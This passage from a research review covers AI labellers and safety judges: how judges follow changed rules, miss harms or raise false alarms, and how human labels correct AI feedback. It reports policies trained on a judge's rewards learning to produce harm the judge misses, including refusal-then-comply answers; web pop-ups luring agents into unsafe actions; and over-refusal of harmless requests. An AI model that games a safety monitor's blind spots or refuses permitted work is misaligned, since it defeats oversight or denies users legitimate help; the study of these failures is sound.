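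*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between what language models produce and what readers respond to. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. Because famous questions attract more votes, the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. For the main tests, they used 3,600 real answers, one at each level for every question. They also asked DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama models to write answers aimed at each level.

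Another language model scored every answer on logic, emotional appeal and expressive style. To make an answer more engaging, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among the real answers, engagement was associated mostly with more emotional appeal and expressive style, and with slightly less explicit reasoning.

The researchers then trained a simple program to predict the target level of the AI answers from these scores, and applied it to the real answers. It was right 24% to 26% of the time across the four model families, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers gave the models a real answer at the target level as an example, accuracy rose to between 28% and 32%, so the scores contain some information about real votes.

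But the study is about writing answers, not labelling them. A model that writes dry answers when asked for engaging ones might still pick the more engaging of two finished answers. The target was also popularity, and an angry or funny answer can attract votes without helping the person who asked.

Zhang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the over-explained parts of the AI answers. People preferred the rewritten answers to matched real human answers in 67.4% of comparisons, although they more often identified the real ones as human. AI answers that explain less can therefore appeal to readers, and developers may be able to fix much of the problem by changing the instructions. The *WorldPM* results also suggest that instructions matter. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to choose among 256 responses. As the reward models were trained on more data, scores from an AI evaluator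 told to value conciseness kept improving, while scores from an evaluator simply asked for the best response peaked much earlier.

AI judges can also favour text from the model family they were built on. *RewardBench 2* had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found a slight preference of this kind whichever dataset the reward models were trained on. A developer who uses one family for both labeller and policy may therefore reinforce its existing style.

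### The tastes of particular people

A labeller needs information about a person to predict that person's choice. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs in a dataset and 55 to 45 on the other half. A labeller who knows nothing about the person can do no better than always pick the majority's choice, which is right 72.5% of the time on average. A larger model can get closer to this limit but can't exceed it without learning something about the person, for example from their earlier choices.

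The 72B reward model's score of 69% on Arena votes could therefore be close to the best possible or well below it, depending on how much voters disagree. Each pair has only one vote, so the data can't show which. Disagreement among voters would also limit the score of a human labeller who doesn't know the user.

Learning from such votes can also make a judge worse at assessing safety. *VERA* (2026) describes judges adapted using Arena preferences and another model's judgments, with no training aimed at safety. On the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, the 8B judge's accuracy fell from 81% to 50%, and the 14B judge's fell from 81% to 57%.

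*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, deals with individual taste in property advertising. Yang's system, AI Realtor, has a component that matches descriptions to the reader's preferences, and Yang evaluated the descriptions with both human and AI feedback. Users in the case studies disagreed about writing style, so a labeller with a single standard for good writing would misjudge some users' preferences, however capable it was. But this is a test of persuasion, and an advertisement that appeals to a buyer isn't necessarily helpful to them.

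### The gap by type of task

These studies measured the shortfalls below against an answer key or real votes, not against human labellers. The last column is about the size of reward models because the studies didn't vary labeller size separately for each type of task.

| Type of task | Closest evidence | Shortfall of AI judges | Does it shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | *RewardBench 2* | 17 points (Claude Opus 4) | Yes, by 5 to 8 points from 8B to 70B |
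| Exact instructions | *RewardBench 2*; IFEval, in Wang and colleagues | 38 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Mixed: 2 to 3 points worse in the first, 3 to 7 better in the second |
| Maths | *RewardBench 2* | 10 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Yes, by 3 to 10 points from 8B to 70B |
| Code | MBPP-Plus, in Wang and colleagues | 18 points (72B reward model) | Yes, by 5 to 6 points from 7B to 72B |
| Open-ended writing | Engagement votes, in Zhang and colleagues | Patterns in AI answers predict real votes no better than chance | |
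| Tastes of particular people | Arena votes, in Wang and colleagues | | Slightly, by 2 to 3 points from 7B to 72B |

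## Which errors in judging harm remain in the strongest labellers?

When judging harm, current models still often stick to the idea of harm they learned in training, even when a developer's written rules differ from it. They also confidently pass some responses that people call harmful. Capability seems to help more with two other errors, sensitivity to the wording of the rules and false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge in these tests, made fewer of both than a smaller judge, but both findings rest on that one model.

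In most of these studies, the judge classifies one text at a time as safe or unsafe, so the errors are more directly relevant to rewards given during training than to preference labels.

### Rules that conflict with training

Constitutional AI assumes that the labeller applies the principles in its prompt. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 13 judges, from the 3B Tiny Aya to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three were models fine-tuned to detect unsafe text.

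The standard rules covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. To apply them, a judge has to identify an item's topic and severity, then work out the verdict the rules give for that combination. Professional annotators had recorded each item's topic and severity, so the researchers could change the rules and still know the right verdicts.

Suppose a user asks where to find help with self-harm, and the assistant replies with a helpline number and the address of a support group. The reply is safe under the standard rules, because resources for victims are low severity and only high-severity content is unsafe. A school might want a stricter version, in which any mention of a listed topic is unsafe, even neutral information, so that a counsellor sees every such conversation. A judge that follows the stricter rules has to reverse its verdict and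 label the same reply unsafe.

Alloula and colleagues suggest that a judge in effect combines the rules with a prior belief from its safety training. Suppose training has left a judge with odds of 1 to 99 that the helpline reply is unsafe, and reading the stricter rules multiplies those odds by 20. The odds are now 20 to 99, or about 17%, so the judge still wrongly answers "safe" even though it has taken the rules into account. If it had started with even odds, the same rules would have raised the probability to 95%.

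The researchers tried the stricter version and another that counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, following the new rules required changing over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Removing the rules changed accuracy by at most about two points. A developer whose rules resemble those of the big AI companies could therefore get good results from a judge that barely uses them.

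Rewording the task helped somewhat. The researchers removed every reference to safety and asked the judges to sort items into categories 1 and 2, with the same definitions as before. This more than doubled the number of changed verdicts on the multilingual prompts. The table compares the judges' balanced accuracy under the two wordings. In each cell, the first figure is for "safe" and "unsafe" and the second is for "1" and "2". Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe items equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

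| Items judged | Standard rules | Self-harm allowed, sexual content banned | Any mention banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in four languages | 67.2 / 68.1 | 57.5 / 68.1 | 54.1 / 55.9 |
| The same prompts with responses | 72.6 / 70.8 | 68.9 / 69.3 | 68.4 / 49.4 |
| English prompts with new slang or events | 66.4 / 67.5 | 62.5 / 64.3 | 63.4 / 62.9 |
| The same prompts with responses | 65.7 / 63.8 | 66.8 / 69.0 | 62.1 / 69.4 |

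Neutral labels raised accuracy in six of the eight tests with changed rules, but by more than three points in only two of them. In one test, accuracy fell by 19 points, to no better than guessing. The judges changed their verdicts more often, but often changed the wrong ones. A developer could try this simple fix, but would need to check it against some human labels before relying on it.

Fine-tuning a judge for safety can make it more rigid. As a control, the researchers used an absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe. On texts about sports and other everyday topics, most judges were right more than 95% of the time, so they can follow an unfamiliar rule when it doesn't clash with their training. Two of the fine-tuned judges, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, did significantly worse. The researchers don't list the third fine-tuned judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard,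 among the failures. OpenAI had trained it to label text under written rules, so the type of fine-tuning may matter more than whether a judge has been fine-tuned at all.

The researchers then applied the sports rule to the multilingual prompts, none of which mention sport, so every prompt counted as safe. Tiny Aya and the Claude models still got 15% to 45% of them wrong. This is a failure to follow instructions, but some developers may prefer it because a judge that keeps flagging abuse regardless of its instructions is harder to misuse.

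More capable models weren't reliably better at adapting to changed rules. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges that adapted most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least. Scores on a standard test of following instructions did not correlate significantly with accuracy in judging harm.

### New slang and other languages

Some errors happen because a judge can't interpret a term in the prompt. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts that use slang or refer to events from after July 2024, near the end of many of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the term raised the judges' average F1 score, which falls with both missed harms and false alarms, by 0.06. GPT-OSS's score rose by 0.09, while Qwen3's fell slightly. With explanations, the weaker Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command A became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irrelevant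 explanations hardly hurt performance.

The researchers were surprised that explanations left more than 70% of verdicts on the multilingual prompts unchanged. This is weak evidence of an error, because an explanation doesn't change which verdict is correct, so a judge that was already right should keep its answer. In one English example, a user asks why everyone online is saying "learn Chinese", and the explanation is that fans say it to athletes who are playing badly. No judge changed its verdict, but none needed to, because the question seems harmless with either meaning.

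A judge that works well in one language may do worse in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge in Korean but ranked seventh in Japanese. Tiny Aya ranked first on a Korean test of general knowledge but last at judging harm in Korean. Part of this could be luck, because with about 195 prompts per language, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of more than six percentage points, which is enough to reorder judges of similar quality.

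Models that scored higher on general and multilingual knowledge tests tended to judge the multilingual prompts more accurately. The average correlation was 0.62, just short of the about 0.63 needed for statistical significance with only ten judges.

These rankings don't show whether judges are generally worse in one language than in another. They also reveal little about cultural differences, because the annotators applied the same rules to all four languages. For example, Alloula and colleagues note that a request about alcohol is acceptable in many countries but not in parts of the Arab world. A developer could put the local standard in the prompt, but the results with changed rules suggest that a judge might not apply it. The study didn't test this directly.

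### The wording of the rules

A judge should change its verdict when the rules change, but not when only their wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both using records of AI agents' actions, such as sharing a user's data. They gave each judge six rules and asked whether the agent had behaved safely.

A language model rewrote the rules by changing the grammar, using synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each version kept the same meaning, including the exceptions and the default verdict in cases of doubt. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often a judge changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same, and subtracted this rate from the rate of changes under the rewrites.

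A separate test used lenient rules in place of strict ones. Under the strict privacy rule, sharing any data with a recipient the user hasn't explicitly authorized is unsafe. Under the lenient rule, sharing is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user didn't authorize the recipient or that sharing causes significant harm.

| Judge | Changed with identical wording | Equivalent rewrites, above that rate | Exceptions moved to the front, above that rate | Changed from strict to lenient |
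|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

Judges reacted more to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, contrary to what Weng and colleagues conclude. Lenient rules changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, while no type of equivalent rewrite added much more than ten percentage points. Of the 516 verdicts that changed between strict and lenient rules, 515 moved in the right direction, from unsafe to safe. The judges clearly took the rules into account, though this doesn't show that the right verdicts changed.

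The smaller effect is still a problem, because moving exceptions changed many verdicts in three of the four cheaper models, even in clear-cut cases. In one example, a judge reversed its verdict on an agent that had refused an illegal request, although the exception was irrelevant to the request. It is debatable whether all of these rewrites were equivalent. In the paper's example, the version with the exception first starts by describing when sharing is acceptable. The researchers treat a very similar rewrite, which describes safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, as a legitimate reason for a judge to change its verdict.

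GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, apparently doesn't have this problem. It changed its verdicts no more often after an equivalent rewrite than after a plain repeat. The researchers still rate it as fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites in clear-cut cases, but they didn't subtract random changes from this figure. Three of the five types of rewrite were equivalent. If two thirds of the cases were clear-cut, as they were for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, random changes alone would give about 40%, so the 31% is no evidence that the wording misled the model.

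A good result with one set of rules isn't conclusive, though. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four cheaper judges to equivalent rewrites of these rules, but the most sensitive to equivalent rewrites of a different set.

These judges responded much more strongly to new rules than those in Alloula and colleagues' study, probably because of what the rules required. Weng and colleagues changed how much evidence of harm a judge needed, and they deliberately included many borderline cases, where a small change in the rules can change the verdict. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to call a neutral question about self-harm unsafe, which contradicts the judges' training much more directly.

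Combining several judges might reduce the effect of wording, because the models changed their verdicts on mostly different cases. If three judges each change 5% of their verdicts after a rewrite, and do so independently, a majority vote changes at most

$$3 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0075$$

or 0.75% of the time. Weng and colleagues derived this limit but didn't test a panel. They also didn't test whether fine-tuning helps.

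### Unsafe actions by agents

A judge may also have to choose the safer of two actions while an agent is carrying out a task. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this choice in its tests of models that can read images. Of its 1,136 pairs of actions, 100 involve a web pop-up meant to lure the agent into an unsafe action, and 82 involve physical hazards of the kind a robot might face. The rest test perception and planning.

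The paper's main example of a capable model that judges safety badly is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 73.4% on perception and 69.6% on planning but only 37.7% on safety. In all three families where the researchers tested two sizes, the larger model was better at judging plans and worse at judging safety:

| Family | Planning, larger model | Planning, smaller model | Safety, larger model | Safety, smaller model |
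|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 73.2% | 58.8% | 39.2% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | 69.6% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B and 7B | 60.1% | 51.8% | 34.3% | 38.7% |

All six models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so each preferred the unsafe action more often than not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in only 15% of the pop-up pairs, probably because the pop-up fooled the judge in the same way it was meant to fool the agent. A weaker model might score higher just by guessing. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model, for example, scored 49% on the pop-ups. The smaller models' higher safety scores are therefore weak evidence that they understood the danger better.

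The researchers also had three small models try each candidate pair and kept only the pairs of medium or high difficulty, which lowers every model's score. All 12 models they tested date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would do. Men and colleagues argue that judges need special training for agent safety, but they didn't train one.

### Missed harms and false alarms

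A judge can fail by passing a harmful response or by flagging a harmless one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe that answers a yes-or-no question with only a probability. To save money, developers can accept Jev's confident verdicts and send the uncertain ones to a stronger, more expensive judge, but Jev's confident errors then never reach the stronger judge.

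A verdict counted as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%. On a public test with human labels, Jev confidently labelled 30 of 267 harmful responses (11%) as harmless, and confidently labelled none of the roughly 1,340 harmless ones as harmful. It may still raise false alarms, because 19% of its verdicts were too uncertain to count.

Other judges make the opposite error more often. In Ren and colleagues' test with companion-chatbot conversations, some models flagged most of the harmless ones. Which error is more common seems to depend more on the judge and the data than on any general tendency of language models.

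Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two open models fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, still confidently missed 11% and 12% of the harmful responses when they could decline to judge the same share of uncertain cases. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 responses that Jev had missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been unrelated to Jev's, it would have missed only about three of those 30. A panel of judges would therefore do less to catch missed harms than to reduce the effects of wording.

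The shared misses could be cases that all three judges find hard, or mistakes in the human labels like those Land and Bikel found in other benchmarks. Nobody checked the 30 responses for such mistakes.

Lee, Moon and colleagues also tested whether stronger models would catch the harmful responses that Jev missed. Two people labelled 200 responses that Llama 3.1 8B had written late in a training run that used Jev as the judge. Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed ended up with a harmful label. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

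The two annotators never both called any of those ten responses harmful, so this may be a less serious weakness in frontier models than it looks. The annotators' overall agreement was poor (kappa of 0.21), and when they disagreed, the final label usually followed one of them. The stronger models may have been right about some of the ten. The result is better evidence that frontier models agree with Jev on disputed cases than that they miss obvious harm, and people often disagree about borderline cases too.

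The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o mini. Among the responses that Jev was unsure about, people considered 31 harmless. GPT-4o mini flagged 18 of these as harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight.

Developers can also require higher confidence before accepting Jev's verdict. Raising the threshold from 93% to 99% cut the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently missed from 11% to 2%. But Jev then passed 63% of all responses to the stronger judge, which removes much of the saving, and that judge still has to label them correctly.

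Adding a sentence to a harmful response rarely changes Jev's verdict. In tests, additions such as a claim that the content was safe changed at most 1.7% of its verdicts and none of the confident ones.

### What the errors do during training

A policy trained on a judge's rewards can learn to exploit the judge's errors, as Bai and colleagues' overtrained policies did. Lee, Moon and colleagues tested whether a policy would learn to produce the harmful responses that Jev misses.

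The training algorithm for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B compared eight responses to the same prompt and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. For a harmful request, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful. For other requests, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal, to discourage the models from refusing everything. A separate judge, Qwen3Guard, measured how much harm remained and was not used in training.

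In the main run with Llama, Qwen3Guard labelled about 1,030 of every 10,000 responses to harmful requests as unsafe during the first 50 steps, and Jev confidently passed 148 of these. In the second half of training, Qwen3Guard labelled about 300 as unsafe, and Jev confidently passed 54 of them. The policy was therefore producing fewer of the harmful responses that Jev missed. The share that Jev missed rose from 14% to 18% only because the harm it could detect fell faster.

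Missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. But it rose in both runs that trained Llama with the same judge and a simpler reward, which was 1 if the probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. Missed harm went from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses to harmful requests in one of these runs, and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other.

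A likely reason is that the simpler reward treats a barely acceptable response like an excellent one. Suppose Jev gives a refusal a 0.1% probability of harm and a subtly harmful answer 5%. The simpler reward gives both a 1. The probability reward gives them 0.999 and 0.95, so training still favours the refusal, even though Jev is confident that both are harmless. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that soft labels worked better than hard ones.

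Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The success rate of the harmful requests in HarmBench fell from 29% before training to about 16% after training with the simple reward, even though the policy produced more of the harm that Jev failed to detect.

The measured change in missed harm also depended on the judge. When WildGuard supplied the probability, checks with Qwen3Guard showed no clear change in missed harm. Checks with a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, showed that it had doubled in one run, from about 1% to 2%. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the user the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe.

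These measurements all depend on AI judges, which seem to exaggerate the amount of missed harm. People labelled as harmful only 13% of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed. The trends may still be right if the exaggeration stayed constant during training, but the human labels cover only the last 50 steps, so they can't show whether it did. The researchers also didn't train a policy on human labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether human feedback would have left less harm undetected.

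False alarms also affected the policies. In two runs, GPT-4o mini judged the responses to harmful requests that Jev was unsure about. Llama refused 50% and 39% of harmless requests that look dangerous in those runs, compared with 26% and 16% when Jev judged alone. Its resistance to harmful requests didn't clearly improve. GPT-4o mini's many false alarms on uncertain cases probably contributed to the extra refusals, since they penalized careful answers along with harmful ones.

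Adding a reward for helpfulness on ordinary requests made the policies more useful. Another language model preferred Llama's answers to those of the untrained model 59% and 53% of the time, up from 23% and 34% with the safety reward alone. The added reward didn't eliminate unnecessary refusals. Qwen2.5 7B refused 18% of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests before training, but 70% in one run and 27% in the other with the helpfulness reward.

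## What do human labels still add when AI labels are cheap?

Human labels can still improve a dataset that AI has mostly labelled, but the benefit depends on which pairs people check and what tools they have. In one 2025 experiment, relabelling a random 6% of pairs by hand made little difference, but relabelling the same number of pairs that the AI had probably got wrong raised accuracy by about 15 points. In another experiment, people working without search engines or AI tools improved a dataset only slightly more than language models did.

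Researchers can also measure how far AI feedback still falls short by adding human labels. If AI labels were as good as human ones, swapping some for human labels should make no difference. Lee and colleagues found no gain from mixing the two for summarization, which could mean that the AI labels were as good, or that the human labels went to pairs the AI had already labelled correctly.

### What a label costs

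*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI built a very large preference dataset with fewer than 20 human labellers, who produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label, and each human label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

To help other developers plan, the researchers assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from language models that have seen similar human-labelled pairs, and $0.01 for an automatic check of an existing label. The AI prices are illustrative round numbers, not measured costs, but the tenfold price difference between human and AI labels roughly matches Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimate.

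At these prices, a developer with $50,000 could buy 100,000 human labels and nothing else. The same money would also pay for 50,000 human labels, 300,000 AI labels and a million automatic checks. (The paper's own version of this example spends the full $50,000 on human and AI labels, then adds several million checks, so it goes over budget.)

Extra labels, however cheap, are worth buying only if they improve the reward model. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs from public datasets to a small starting set, the reward model did no better.

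### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to find the AI's mistakes without having people read everything. They had GPT-4o label Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to check those same labels.

Suppose GPT-4o preferred response A to response B in two different pairs. In the first, the reward model trained on these labels scores A 2.5 points above B, so the label fits the pattern of the other labels. In the second, it scores A 1.8 points below B, so the label contradicts that pattern and is probably a mistake or a hard case.

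The researchers sorted all the pairs by this gap. They automatically flipped the labels with the most negative gaps and had people label the pairs just above those. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with the larger gaps, leaving out many of the doubtful AI labels. They repeated the process for several rounds on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

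Human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. Human labels for 7% of the summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for dialogue, and about five times as much for summaries.

Random relabelling does so little because most of the labels it replaces are already correct. If GPT-4o gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong, relabelling a random 6% corrects only about 1.5% of all labels. Relabelling a targeted 6% could correct at most 6% of all labels, so the 15-point gain must come mostly from the reward model applying what it learned from the corrected pairs to similar ones.

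Human labels helped only when they had enough influence. In a separate test on dialogue, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%. Five rounds with human labels reached 75.8%, and the full method, which also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels, reached 87.7%. Mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels added almost nothing, which fits Lee and colleagues' result.

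Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training labels | Dialogue, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| AI, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
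| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

On dialogue, AI labels alone produced a policy no better than SFT. On summaries, they came within a point of human labels when GPT-4o was the labeller. The targeted mixture did slightly better than human labels alone on both tasks. The researchers attribute this to cleaner data, because their method also leaves out doubtful pairs and the final reward model relabels everything. But a lead of about two points, as scored by an AI judge, is weak evidence that people would prefer its policies.

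The accuracy figures are also suspiciously high. After the reward model relabelled the whole dialogue dataset, a model trained on the new labels reached 91.8% on the test pairs. Google's reward models, trained on human labels from the same collection, predicted only 72% to 76% of human choices. The "human" labels in this test were probably much more consistent than the crowdworkers' original labels. With ordinary crowd labels, some of the corrections would be wrong, and the gains would be smaller.

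Another limitation is that the method finds only AI errors that contradict the AI's other labels. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer response, the reward model would learn this preference and give those pairs large positive gaps, so people would check almost none of them. Xu and colleagues do have people look at a sample of the pairs with the largest gaps, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch only a major misunderstanding of the task.

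### Human labels as examples for the AI labeller

For Skywork's method, Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million labelled pairs from more than 40 public sources. Many of the labels came from language models, and many were wrong. People checked a small part of the collection, and their labels then guided the AI models that checked the rest.

For each pair in the first stage, language models wrote a short description of the task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good response should contain. Human labellers used this description to choose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

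The researchers then tested a reward model trained on AI labels on the human-checked pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence increased, for example four if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers repeated this eight times and covered a little under a million pairs.

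The second stage was automated. The researchers trained a reward model only on human-checked labels. They used it with the best reward model from the first stage, and sometimes the language models, to decide which of the remaining labels to keep. This left 26 million pairs. For an experimental version of their final reward model, they also added pairs from the rejected pool with the labels reversed.

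To see which type of labelling agreed best with the human-checked labels, the researchers relabelled those pairs in four ways:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

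Language models alone were 6 points behind unaided people on objective pairs and 13 points behind on subjective ones. This fits the evidence that AI judges do worse on questions of taste than on questions of fact. With human-checked examples, the models did better than unaided people on both kinds of pair, so they seem to have lacked information about what this team wanted more than the ability to apply it.

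The human-checked labels are not a neutral standard, though. The labellers followed guidelines that language models had written, which should have made their choices easier for a language model to predict. The paper acknowledges that this approach is less flexible than asking people what they prefer and may miss minority views. The labellers also started with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide on, so the human labels were concentrated on tasks like fact-checking and code, where AI labellers do relatively well.

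### How much of the improvement came from people?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested what human labels add by comparing reward models' average scores on a group of benchmarks. In the first round, checking labels with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-checked pairs to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with plain AI labelling.

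A second test varied how much help the people had. The starting reward model scored 71.0:

| What the human labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written description and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search engines and AI tools as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points from unaided people could be chance, because each group of labels covered different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. Most of the benefit appeared only once people could look things up and use AI models, so crediting it to human judgment alone would be misleading. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model with the same tools could have done the checking without a person.

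Over all eight rounds, the process with human labels did clearly better than one using only AI checks:

| Training data after eight rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, unchecked | 72.2 |
| AI checks only | 74.2 |
| AI checks only, with rejected labels reversed | 74.5 |
| With human labels | 79.0 |
| With human labels and rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

With human guidance, a rejected label was usually wrong, so reversing it produced useful data. In a separate check of the second stage, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of the kept labels. When two older reward models filtered the labels instead, people agreed with only 60% of the reversed labels.

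These results are for reward models, not policies. Skywork's reward models produced good policies in a further test, but the researchers didn't train a policy using the version with only AI checks, so we don't know how the human labels affect a policy's behaviour.

The benchmark scores are also questionable. Land and Bikel's audit found that the final 8B reward model agreed with unusually many errors in the benchmarks' answer keys. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter search later found no further overlap. Whatever made their model agree with those errors may still have inflated the scores in these tests.

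A judge combining the language models that had labelled the data averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the main 8B reward model at 85.8. The judge scored higher on questions with checkable answers, while the experimental version of the reward model, which scored 88.6 overall, did better on questions involving people's preferences. The human-guided process therefore produced a small model about as good as a group of much larger ones combined, which saves a lot of money but isn't clear evidence of better judgment.

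The labelling models have also improved since then. The researchers say they couldn't afford to run fully automatic labelling with the latest reasoning models, so the gap between the two processes may now be smaller.

### Human labels can also be the wrong ones

How useful a human label is depends on the question the person answered. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena predicted other Arena votes best, at 69.4%, compared with 64.4% for one trained on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with AI labels. But the UltraFeedback model had a higher average score across all seven benchmarks, 68.8 compared with 61.7 for the Arena model.

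Arena votes therefore seem to contain information about Arena users' tastes that AI labels lack, but little that helps a reward model judge maths or safety. Part of the five-point lead may come from overlap between the training and test votes, which come from the same website.

Anthropic's human-labelled harmlessness and red-teaming data was the worst of the 39 datasets. The reward model trained on it predicted only 42% of Arena votes, worse than guessing, so it apparently learned to give higher scores to responses that ordinary users like less. A possible reason, according to Chehbouni and colleagues' audit, is that many of the preferred responses in that data were harmless only because they failed to answer.

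### Using human labels to correct the AI's bias

Developers can also use human labels to measure an AI labeller's errors, rather than to replace its labels one by one. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. An AI labeller picks the longer one in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People and the AI then each label another 500 pairs. The AI picks the longer response in 71% of these, and people pick it in 58%.

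The AI evidently overrates length by about 13 points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 70 − 13 = 57%. This correction doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, but estimating an average doesn't require knowing that.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. Instead of correcting a percentage, they correct the loss that the policy is trained to minimize:

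$$\text{corrected loss} = L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large set}} - \big(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small set}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small set}}\big)$$

For example, a policy might have an average loss of 0.60 on the large set with AI labels. On the small set, its loss might be 0.61 with AI labels and 0.68 with human labels. The corrected loss would be 0.60 − (0.61 − 0.68) = 0.67, so the AI labels made the policy look closer to human preferences than it was. Training recalculates the correction as the policy changes, so the policy gains less from copying the AI's bias.

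Whether the AI labels are worth including depends on how often the AI and people disagree. In the length example, the 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 58% with a margin of error of 4.3 points. If the AI and people disagree on 17% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of 3.5 points, the same as about 745 human labels would give. But if they disagree on 40% of pairs, with the same 13-point bias, the margin is 5.5 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels.

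Xia and colleagues prove that the part of the error that comes from the small set of human labels grows with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the AI labeller disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. A labeller that disagrees half as often therefore needs only half as many human labels for the same precision. Because human labels contain mistakes, even a perfect AI labeller would sometimes disagree with them.

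The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **The human labels represent the preferences that matter.** The method moves the policy towards whatever the labellers chose, so if they liked responses with dead links, the corrected policy will too.
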